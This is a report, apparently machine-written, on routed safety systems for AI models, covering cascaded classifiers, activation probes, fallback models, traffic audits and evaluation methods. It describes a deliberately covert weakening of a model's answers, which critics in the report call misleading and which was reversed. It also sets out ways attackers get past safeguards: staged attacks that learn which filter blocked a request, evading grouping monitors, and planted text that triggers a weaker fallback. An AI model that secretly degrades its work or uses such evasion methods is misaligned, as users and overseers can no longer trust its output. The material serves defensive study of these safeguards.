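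The refusal reason is unusually informative because an attacker can use it to tell which layer of protection stopped a request. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier both appear as a "refusal", but the category identifies the classifier. A block can also arrive partway through an answer, which suggests that the request passed the first check.

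A safety fallback reveals more than a topic gate does, because the change of model shows the gate's verdict. When a topic gate escalates a harmless question and the monitor clears it, the same model answers as usual, and a delay may be the only clue. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could give a clearer clue, because they pause the text on the screen while a second check runs. If the text resumes, a user could guess that the first check flagged it and the second cleared it.

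### Attacking a pipeline one stage at a time

The best evidence on stage-by-stage feedback comes from *STACK*, which FAR.AI first published in June 2025. McKenzie and colleagues classify an attacker's access along two dimensions. Opacity is about each component, and whether the attacker can see its inner workings or only its yes-or-no verdicts. Separability is about how well he can tell the components apart:

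- In a separable pipeline, he can query each component on its own.
- In a semi-separable pipeline, he has to send requests through the whole system but can see which component blocked them.
- In an inseparable pipeline, he learns only that something blocked the request.

The researchers protected Qwen3-14B, an open model, and set the pipeline's two filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they describe as impractically strict for most products. An attack counted as successful on a request if a judge model rated the answer to any of up to 40 rephrasings as maximally harmful.

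| Attack | Access to the target pipeline | Success on catastrophic-misuse requests |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing attack | Verdicts only, without adapting to them | 0% |
| *STACK* | Semi-separable, verdicts only | 71% |
| *STACK*, prepared on a substitute pipeline | Inseparable, verdicts only | 33% |

The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't measure the value of knowing the stage, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. For example, the attacker had full access to the substitute pipeline, but its filters were simpler than the target's. The 71% also comes from the best of four versions of the attack. The 33% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's separate components. They expect an attacker could make the same choice by testing the whole pipeline, but they didn't test this.

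The weaker attack sent the target at most 40 queries per request, so a provider watching its traffic would have less to notice. It also took 15 hours of computation on a high-end chip to prepare, compared with 507 hours for the stronger attack.

McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a query. With GPT-5, an attacker could infer this over several queries from side channels, which are unintended clues such as timing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models and safeguards, so it is unclear how well this approach would work today.

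### Hiding the stage

*STACK* advises providers to make all refusals look alike, whichever component produces them. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the main model can write the refusal. To hide differences in timing, the provider can run every stage even after an early one has flagged the request. To make it harder for attackers to practise on a substitute, the paper recommends keeping the safeguards and closely related models out of public moderation tools and open releases, and training the safeguards on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

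The advice on timing is affordable in the pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues studied, where only blocked requests skip a stage. In a cascade, nearly all requests are unflagged and skip the strong check. In the report's first cost example, the cascade cost a fifth as much as running the strong check on everything, while running both stages on every request would cost 110% as much. A provider could instead delay unflagged requests artificially, which needs no extra computation but makes everybody wait.

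Even with perfect concealment, the attacker still learns whether he got an answer, and that can be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) gave two automated attacks only an "allowed" or "blocked" verdict from a language-model filter. One attack got past the filter for 77% of harmful requests, using up to 250,000 queries per request, and the other for 80%, using up to 9,600. Hiding the stage may therefore still help by making attacks longer and easier to notice.

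### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further than hiding the stage when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the model's system card, it announced a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user, so users could read about the policy but not see when it was applied. The methods included modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activations, according to the card's original passage, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

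Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company added the restriction because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company explained the secrecy in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026): "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, but an invisible safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

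Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less capable without notice misleads its users. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and hacking, and suspected it was protecting its competitive position. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes former White House adviser Dean Ball, who said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase the imbalance of power.

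*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, considers Anthropic's reasons for limiting frontier development legitimate, even if they are partly competitive, but calls hiding the intervention a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, and the API returns a reason. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust.

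The case for secrecy has some force, because an attacker can't easily distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. But a large rival laboratory, the kind of user the restriction targeted, could repeat its tests and compare the answers with another model's. A harmless user whom the classifier wrongly flags is worse off, because he doesn't know to rephrase the request, complain or use a different model, and he may rely on the bad answer. The advice in *STACK* doesn't support this kind of secrecy either, because it would hide which component refused but not the refusal itself.

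### Charging for blocked requests

A provider can also leave the signals visible but make them more expensive to collect. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in June 2026 a request that Fable 5's classifiers blocked before any output cost nothing and didn't count against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time. An attacker could therefore collect refusals almost for free.

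The current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has changed both rules. Every blocked request now counts against the rate limit, and Anthropic charges for three of the five named categories even if the block comes before any output:

| Category | Charge before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier language-model development | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Yes |
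| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

The developer documentation gives the purpose as disrupting attempts to get around the safeguards "at scale". The help pages for Fable 5 and Opus 5 describe the measure as intended "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Anthropic chose the categories where its false positives were lowest as of September 2026, and notes in the documentation that the list may change.

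The charge is probably too small to stop a determined attacker. The documentation's example of a blocked request has 412 input tokens, which would cost 0.4 cents at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million. At that length, 250,000 blocked requests, the larger budget in Sabolić and colleagues' tests, would cost about $1,030. An innocent biologist could pay more per blocked request, because one with 200,000 tokens of documents would cost $2 before any discount for stored text. The rate limit may slow an attacker more than the charge does, unless he has many accounts.

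### What the provider can learn from the same signals

The provider can usually see much more than the attacker. It can log the threshold and each request's score, account and verdict at every stage. In these logs, an attacker searching for the threshold tends to leave a series of similar requests that score just above or below it.

Suppose 0.5% of ordinary requests score just below a gate's threshold. In 200 requests from one account, the provider would expect to find one. If the requests were independent, the chance of finding ten or more would be less than one in ten million. But real requests aren't independent. A toxicology student might ask borderline questions for a whole term, and Anthropic's help pages suggest editing a blocked message and trying again. A cluster of near misses therefore justifies reviewing an account, but not closing it automatically.

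Attackers can avoid this kind of review by spreading their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that resell access to Claude, including to companies that use its answers to train their own models (distillation). Anthropic detected one distillation campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Detection across accounts is therefore possible, at least for operations this large. Someone who needs answers to a few dozen biology questions would leave much less evidence.

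After developing Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that is difficult to stop by checking one interaction at a time, the government institute UK AISI recommended monitoring batches of traffic for suspicious patterns. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that does this in real time. For each new request, it retrieves similar activity from other accounts and checks whether the requests together could be a joint attack. The monitor adds little delay for most users, but the slowest 1% of requests take noticeably longer, so an attacker might learn something from the timing.

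Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, which groups requests by meaning. Once a group contains five requests, a second language model decides whether they are part of an attack. The table gives the share of 35 harmful requests that got past the defence.

| Attack | Filter on single requests | With the group monitor | Adapted to the group monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |
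| PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The grouping is a routing step, because the second model runs only on groups that have grown large enough. One of the adapted attacks succeeded by preventing such groups from forming, and another by misleading the second model. For the first, the researchers assumed a worst case in which the attacker knew the defender's grouping settings. A third attack got the monitor to block harmless topics for ordinary users. A provider therefore can't rely on the monitor against attackers who know about it, though it does stop those who don't.

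A provider also can't learn from grouping requests who is behind them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* kept the visible traffic the same but varied whether a group of requests came from people pooling their answers or from unconnected users. A monitor that sees only the text has to treat the two cases alike, so the provider needs other evidence about the accounts. Anthropic already considers "account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5.

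Many companies that use routers may not be monitoring these signals. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, an August survey of open problems in agent security, point out that records of routing decisions could reveal silent downgrades to weaker models and attacks that run up costs, but that current monitoring frameworks don't include these records. Frameworks for tracing the origin of software components don't cover routers either, so an operator may not know what data a router was trained on. The survey also finds little research on how a changed route affects the tools an agent uses later or the work it passes to other agents. Some of the data needed already exists, since Anthropic's API records every attempt and Microsoft's router names the model that answered. Lotfi and colleagues want audit records to include routing decisions as standard, so that an investigator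 can see which model handled each step.

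## Which designs hold up better?

Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of designs. They rebuilt Anthropic's safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in three steps. After each step, they measured how much computation it used and paid red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks. They named the result Constitutional Classifiers++, after the "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic uses these rules to generate the classifiers' training examples.

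### Checking the answer together with the request

The older safeguard used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and attackers had learned to fool each separately. In the first step, the team replaced both with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request before the model starts to answer, then scores each new batch of tokens as the model writes, using the request and the answer so far as context. The computer stores its work on the earlier text so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

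This change needed no new training method. The team's ordinary input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well as an exchange classifier. The change used more compute because this model replaced a smaller classifier for checking answers.

Red teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the newer safeguard, about half the rate for the older one. Only one got the model to answer all eight test questions, and its discoverer reported spending 100 hours on it. The four equivalent attacks on the older safeguard took an average of 27 hours each.

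### Adding a cheaper first stage

In the second step, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one to save money. It costs about a third as much to run and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that, because it runs on everything.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. But a newer main classifier and better engineering would have cut compute threefold without a cascade, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8 to the reduction.

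Because a flag only triggers another check, the first stage can flag far more traffic than the system refuses. Out of every million exchanges, the first stage escalates about 100,000 and the system refuses about 360. The team could therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, even though the small classifier isn't very precise.

### Using a probe as the gate

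In the third step, the team replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run.

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would lead the probe to score this opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The team avoided this by giving more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

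A probe that used every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of successful attacks in about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red teaming. That was nearly as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. The team chose each combination's weights using the test data, which may slightly overstate the advantage, but equal weights did almost as well.

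In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are raw scores, where zero means that harmful and harmless are equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the system refuses even though the classifier alone would have allowed the answer. If the probe gives only 1, the final score is −0.35 and the answer continues.

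A disguise that gets past the second classifier may still fail, because the probe's score also counts in the final decision. It would succeed in a cascade where only the second classifier's score counts. An attacker can still prevent the second classifier from running by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold, but the score has to stay there for the whole answer, which is harder than getting a single request past a topic gate.

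The new system costs about an eighth as much as the previous one, which matches the earlier figures. On a scale where the older safeguard costs 100, the previous system, a two-stage cascade, cost 27.8, and its second stage made up 23% of that, or 6.4. The new system's first stage is free and it escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, so its cost is 6.4 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5, about an eighth of 27.8.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in live traffic |
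|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. How much refusals fell depends on the baseline, since Anthropic's original safeguard refused 0.38% of traffic but the version the team rebuilt for this comparison refused 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Its refusal rate was measured during a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything.

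### How far to trust the vulnerability counts

The differences in robustness rest on very few discoveries. If the final system were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, red teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were only as robust as the oldest system, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The counts alone give better evidence that the two-stage cascade improved on the oldest system, because it was tested with more queries. At the oldest system's rate, red teamers would find five or fewer vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries about 5% of the time.

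These calculations treat queries as independent and the tests as otherwise equal, but the tests differed. Before testing the two cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. They also gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, and access that didn't use up credits. Better guidance should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but free access might encourage more wasteful queries and so lower the rate of discoveries per query, so the net effect is unclear. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

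No paid participant found an attack on either cascade that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. So the final system may still have a universal jailbreak, even though 1,736 hours of testing found none. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is another reason for caution, because this automated attack later evaded one of Anthropic's classifiers on more than 90% of harmful prompts.

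The team also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. If a fault stops the classifier from receiving part of a conversation, the classifier can't flag that part, however accurate it is. A cascade has more connections than a single classifier, so it has more places where such faults can occur.

### Google's two thresholds

Google's design for Gemini also starts with a probe, but Kramár and colleagues gave it two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies the uncertain ones in between.

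| Probe's score | Anthropic's final system | Google's cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer continues | Probe allows the prompt |
| Middle | Second classifier runs and the scores are combined | Language model decides |
| High | Second classifier runs and the scores are combined | Probe flags the prompt |

The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One version of the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it sent roughly 2% of prompts to Flash. A version that sent 8% had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was wide. The error measure gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic, so it suits a product with many harmless users better than one where a single miss could be catastrophic.

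The upper threshold probably saves little computation, because very high scores should be rare. Its main benefit may be that the system still flags a prompt whose disguise fools the language model but leaves the probe's score very high. But nothing corrects the probe's most confident false positives. With Anthropic's weighted score, a second classifier can still outweigh the probe if it scores the prompt as very safe.

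Kramár and colleagues also addressed harmful questions hidden in long documents. Many probes average their readings over the whole text, so a few suspicious tokens barely change the result. The researchers' MultiMax probe instead uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns, and harmless padding doesn't lower that maximum. The experiments covered only prompts, though, while Anthropic's probe also has a chance to catch the attack as the answer develops.

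A confident low score ends the check in both designs, so neither gives much protection against an input that makes the probe confidently wrong.

### What mistakes cost when a weaker model answers

The cost of a mistake depends on what happens after a flag:

| Result of a flag | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Extra computation and perhaps a delay | The strong check never runs |
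| Refusal | The user gets no answer | The user may get dangerous help |
| Fallback | The user gets a weaker answer | The user may get dangerous help from the most capable model |

These costs determine how suspicious a request should be before the system flags it. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, F the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one, and H the harm that flagging a harmful one prevents. Flagging is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)F, or

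p > F / (F + H).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that refusing a harmless request does 10 units of harm, giving it a weaker answer does 1, and missing a harmful request does 10,000. A system that refuses flagged requests should flag those that are more than 0.1% likely to be harmful. A system that instead gives them a weaker answer should flag anything above 0.01%, so it can reasonably flag far more harmless requests.

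This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help. If it gives 90% as much help as the stronger model, the fallback prevents only 1,000 of the 10,000 in harm, and the threshold rises back to 0.1%. A fallback therefore works best when the two models differ a lot in dangerous ability.

That difference was small in a case from June 2026. Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model for over two weeks. Anthropic's investigation, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Sending those requests to a weaker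 model would therefore have withheld almost nothing.

OpenAI reportedly used a fallback too, rerouting suspected hacking requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. This is less well documented than Anthropic's arrangement. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, describes classifier-based monitors but not a switch of models.

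Those models may have differed little in ability on short tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the new model scored 90% on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications, while GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of the fallback model, scored 87%. The two also performed equally well on professional hacking puzzles. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which include attacks on simulated networks. If GPT-5.2 is about as capable as its coding version, falling back to it would hinder long operations more than single exploits.

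A fallback model can also introduce a weakness. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If the older model is easier to manipulate, an attacker might try to trigger the switch by planting text in a file or web page that the main model reads. This would help an attacker who wants to hijack someone else's AI agent, but not one who wants the stronger model's knowledge of biology. A provider therefore has to test the fallback model as thoroughly as the main one.

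### Fable's filters since launch

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's launch safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with the probe-based system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests, but the Fable filters were clearly much broader. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

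The effect of a flag also depended on how people used the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that API users got a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback. A false positive could therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer but cause an API user's program to fail.

Outside testers could measure some of the loss because Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos with more permissive ones. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks were unrelated to hacking.

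Anthropic has since tightened its cyber filter and loosened its biology filter. To fix the bypass that Amazon found, it trained a new cyber classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. The August update to the biology filter reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. According to Anthropic, it mainly helped with questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback.

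Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement didn't give a miss rate. The 85% reduction is a large benefit to users, but without a miss rate, readers can't tell how much risk the company accepted in return. A better classifier can reduce false positives without missing more harmful requests, but a narrower filter also has a smaller margin for error.

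The fallback models have changed as well:

| Model | Flagged biology goes to | Flagged hacking goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, current rules | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No biology fallback | Opus 4.8 |

Opus 5.5 illustrates why these arrangements need regular review. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 its fallback. A provider that automatically used its second-newest model as the fallback could give flagged users the abilities it wanted to withhold.

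Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, continues the same general approach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two models differ only in how permissive their safeguards are. Anthropic's help page on model switching lists fallback models only for Fable 5 and 5.1, so those for Fable 5.2 may differ from the ones in the table.

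### Escalating what the gate doesn't know

A provider can reduce its dependence on the gate by sending unfamiliar inputs to the strong check regardless of their score. Google's middle band sends only some of them, because unfamiliar inputs don't always get uncertain scores. A probe may give an unknown cipher a confidently low score, just as Vangala and Vangala's tweet classifier mislabelled Oromo with high confidence.

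The provider therefore needs a separate way to detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the gate. It could check whether the gate's training data included the language, whether the text breaks into unusually short tokens, or whether the conversation is longer than anything in the gate's tests. For a model router, it could add a detector for rerouting text, such as RerouteGuard. These checks only have to flag that the gate's score may be unreliable, without identifying the harm.

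As with unfamiliar languages, the overhead is small if such inputs are rare, but a fallback system would need a second check before it switched models.

This measure should work best against ciphers, odd encodings and meaningless added text. It should do little against a dangerous request presented as ordinary research, because such text is familiar. Attackers who know the rule also have a reason to choose disguises that look normal, though these may be harder to make than gibberish.

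### Auditing requests that the gate passed

A provider can also send a random sample of unflagged traffic to the strong check. An attacker can't avoid this by changing his wording, because the selection doesn't depend on the text. If the provider audits a share a of the traffic and an attacker sends n harmful requests past the gate, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

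For a 1% audit and 100 harmful requests, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Harmful requests past the gate | 0.1% audit | 1% audit | 5% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The strong check also has to recognise the request. If its recall is 0.84, roughly that of the reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent on hard cases, the 63% falls to about 57%. It would fall much further if the attacker's disguise also worked on the strong check.

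Audits help the provider find flaws in the gate, but they are a poor way to block individual answers. In the 1% example, the provider audits an average of one of the 100 requests and lets the other 99 through. When an audit reveals a flaw, the provider can search the account's history, look for similar requests and retrain the gate. Audits are therefore most useful against long projects and widely shared jailbreaks, and least useful against someone who needs only one answer.

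Auditing takes little extra compute. In the report's first cost example, the cascade used 20% as much compute as running the strong check on everything, and auditing 1% of the unflagged requests would raise that to 20.9%. If the audit runs after the user has received the answer, it also causes no delay.

False alarms are the larger burden. Suppose a million unflagged requests include 100 harmful ones. A 1% audit examines 10,000 requests, of which about one is harmful. If the strong check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, reviewers get about 50 false alarms for each harmful request they find. Harmful requests may well be rarer, which would make the ratio worse.

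The provider can improve the odds by auditing some traffic more heavily, such as requests that score just below the threshold. Suppose a tenth of the traffic contains half of the harmful requests. Auditing 5% of that tenth and 0.56% of the rest still covers 1% of all traffic, but raises the chance of sampling at least one of 100 harmful requests from 63% to 94%. The provider still needs to audit some traffic purely at random, because its idea of which traffic is suspicious could miss the same requests the gate misses.

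Whether the provider audits a sample of requests or of accounts also matters. If one account sends all 100 harmful requests, auditing 1% of accounts has only a 1% chance of selecting that account, while auditing 1% of requests has a 63% chance of selecting at least one of the harmful ones. But a task divided into harmless questions may look suspicious only as a whole, so the reviewer also needs to see the rest of the conversation.

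### Verified access for professionals

Some requests remain ambiguous however carefully a classifier examines them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might be a developer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit someone else's program. Information about the user can help distinguish these cases.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. It uses identity and other signs of trust to decide who can do higher-risk security work, and has an invitation-only level for teams that need more permissive models. Verified users are still not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

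Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Organisations that pass verification can use models, including Mythos 5.2, with fewer restrictions in their field. Access depends on the model, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 isn't currently available in its cybersecurity programme.

Verifying professionals also makes it easier to keep a broad filter for everyone else. Suppose a biology filter flags 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. If verified professionals sent 8,000 of the harmless ones and can now use a more permissive service, the filter flags only 2,000 requests. Its false positives fall by about 80%, and its precision rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, without a change to the classifier. A provider could then examine the remaining flags more closely.

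An attacker can still try to get around the filter by getting onto the approved path, whether by stealing a verified account, inventing an employer or misusing a real job. If he succeeds, he could gain more than someone who slips a single request past a gate, since his whole project would face lighter restrictions. Verified traffic therefore still needs monitoring and random audits, with rules suited to professional work.

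Verification also favours people with a recognised employer. Anthropic's life-sciences programme admits organisations, so students and independent researchers may have to keep using the fallback. Checking identities quickly is hard too. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

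## How should a routed safety system be tested?

Most safeguard tests end in one number, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. In a routed system, that number combines the gate's misses, the monitor's misses and the model's own refusals, so two systems can get the same score for opposite reasons. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 disguised harmful requests to each of two invented pipelines, and the model would answer a quarter of them if no monitor intervened:

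| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate recall | 60% | 96% |
| Monitor's recall on the harmful answers that reach it | 80% | 50% |
| Harmful answers on the escalated branch | 30 of 600 (5%) | 120 of 960 (12.5%) |
| Harmful answers on the other branch | 100 of 400 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Harmful answers overall | 13% | 13% |

System A needs a better gate and System B needs a better monitor, but an engineer who has only the 13% figure can't tell which fix a system needs. A tester should therefore report the gate's recall on disguised requests, each later stage's recall on what reached it, and the rate of harm on each branch.

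The middle figure is the easiest to get wrong, because a stage that does well on ideal inputs may do worse on the previous stage's actual output. *X-LocVul* (2026), which audits chained tools for finding flaws in code, warns for this reason that separate scores for each component aren't enough. The same caution applies to OpenAI's separate recall figures for ChatGPT agent.

It also helps to run the monitor on the requests the gate missed. If the monitor misses them too, lowering the gate's threshold will cost more money without stopping those requests.

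Some researchers already report results this way. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) counts right and wrong verdicts for each stage of its cascade, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends a joint table of outcomes instead of only an attack success rate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) gives each stage its own test set and risk limit, and allows deployment only if every stage passes. But such guarantees assume that future requests resemble the test set, and an attacker can deliberately send requests that differ from it.

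### Choosing a fair comparison

A safety router predicts which of several models will handle a request most safely. To find out whether it helps, researchers compare it with the simplest alternative, using one model for every request. The result can depend on how they choose that model.

An honest comparator is the model that did best on the training data, which an operator could choose in advance. An in-sample comparator is the model that did best on the test data, which no operator could choose in advance because that requires the test answers. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, point out that a major routing benchmark chooses its comparator in hindsight, while its routers must handle unseen requests.

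They measured the effect on HELM Safety, using 393 harmful requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges rated it harmful. When they split the requests at random, the in-sample comparator's harm rate was 0.003 to 0.030 lower than the honest comparator's, depending on how many models were available. When they kept whole categories out of training, the gap grew to between 0.045 and 0.113. The model that is safest on familiar categories is often not the safest on new ones, so choosing a model with hindsight gives a larger advantage.

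A separate run with two models available, again holding out whole categories, shows how this can reverse a conclusion. The figures are averages over 200 model pairs.

| Policy | Rate of harmful answers | Compared with the router |
|---|---|---|
| Honest single model | 0.2299 | 0.0071 higher |
| Router | 0.2228 | |
| In-sample single model | 0.1873 | 0.0355 lower |

Over 10,000 such requests, the router would give 71 fewer harmful answers than the single model chosen out of sample and 355 more than the one chosen in sample. A researcher who compared the router only with the in-sample model would conclude that routing made the system less safe, even though the router was slightly safer than anything else the operator could have chosen.

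With all 44 models available, no router could beat the in-sample comparator. It gave no harmful answers, because each test portion had at least one model with a perfect record. The gap in this case depended heavily on the judge. It was 0.113 when either judge's verdict counted, but 0.012 when only the GPT judge's did. The two-model gap varied much less between judges.

### How much did routing help?

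Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that safety routing adds little benefit on these benchmarks, even in an honest comparison. In 91% of the two-model cases with held-out categories, the router sent every request to the same model the honest comparator used, and the median difference between the router and the comparator was zero. About 98% of the router's small average advantage came from picking a better single model rather than from sending different requests to different models.

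They also found little room for improvement on AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions planted in what they read. A perfect router that chose a model before the agent started work would lower the rate of harm by at most two percentage points, because the best model already resisted nearly every attack in the data.

The conclusion has several limits:

- When test requests came from familiar categories, the router beat even the in-sample comparator, by 0.015 to 0.036. An operator whose traffic never changes could therefore benefit from routing. Attackers have every reason to try something new, so held-out categories are probably the better guide to safety.
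- The comparator effect was large only on HELM Safety. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven collections of safety data, and three met the criterion they had set in advance. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts, holding out categories raised the gap only from 0.0002 to 0.0053.
- None of the collections had several models with serious but different weaknesses, which is where a router should help most.
- The routers chose among models by predicted harm. The experiments don't measure the value of a topic gate that decides whether a monitor runs, or of a fallback that withholds a dangerous ability.

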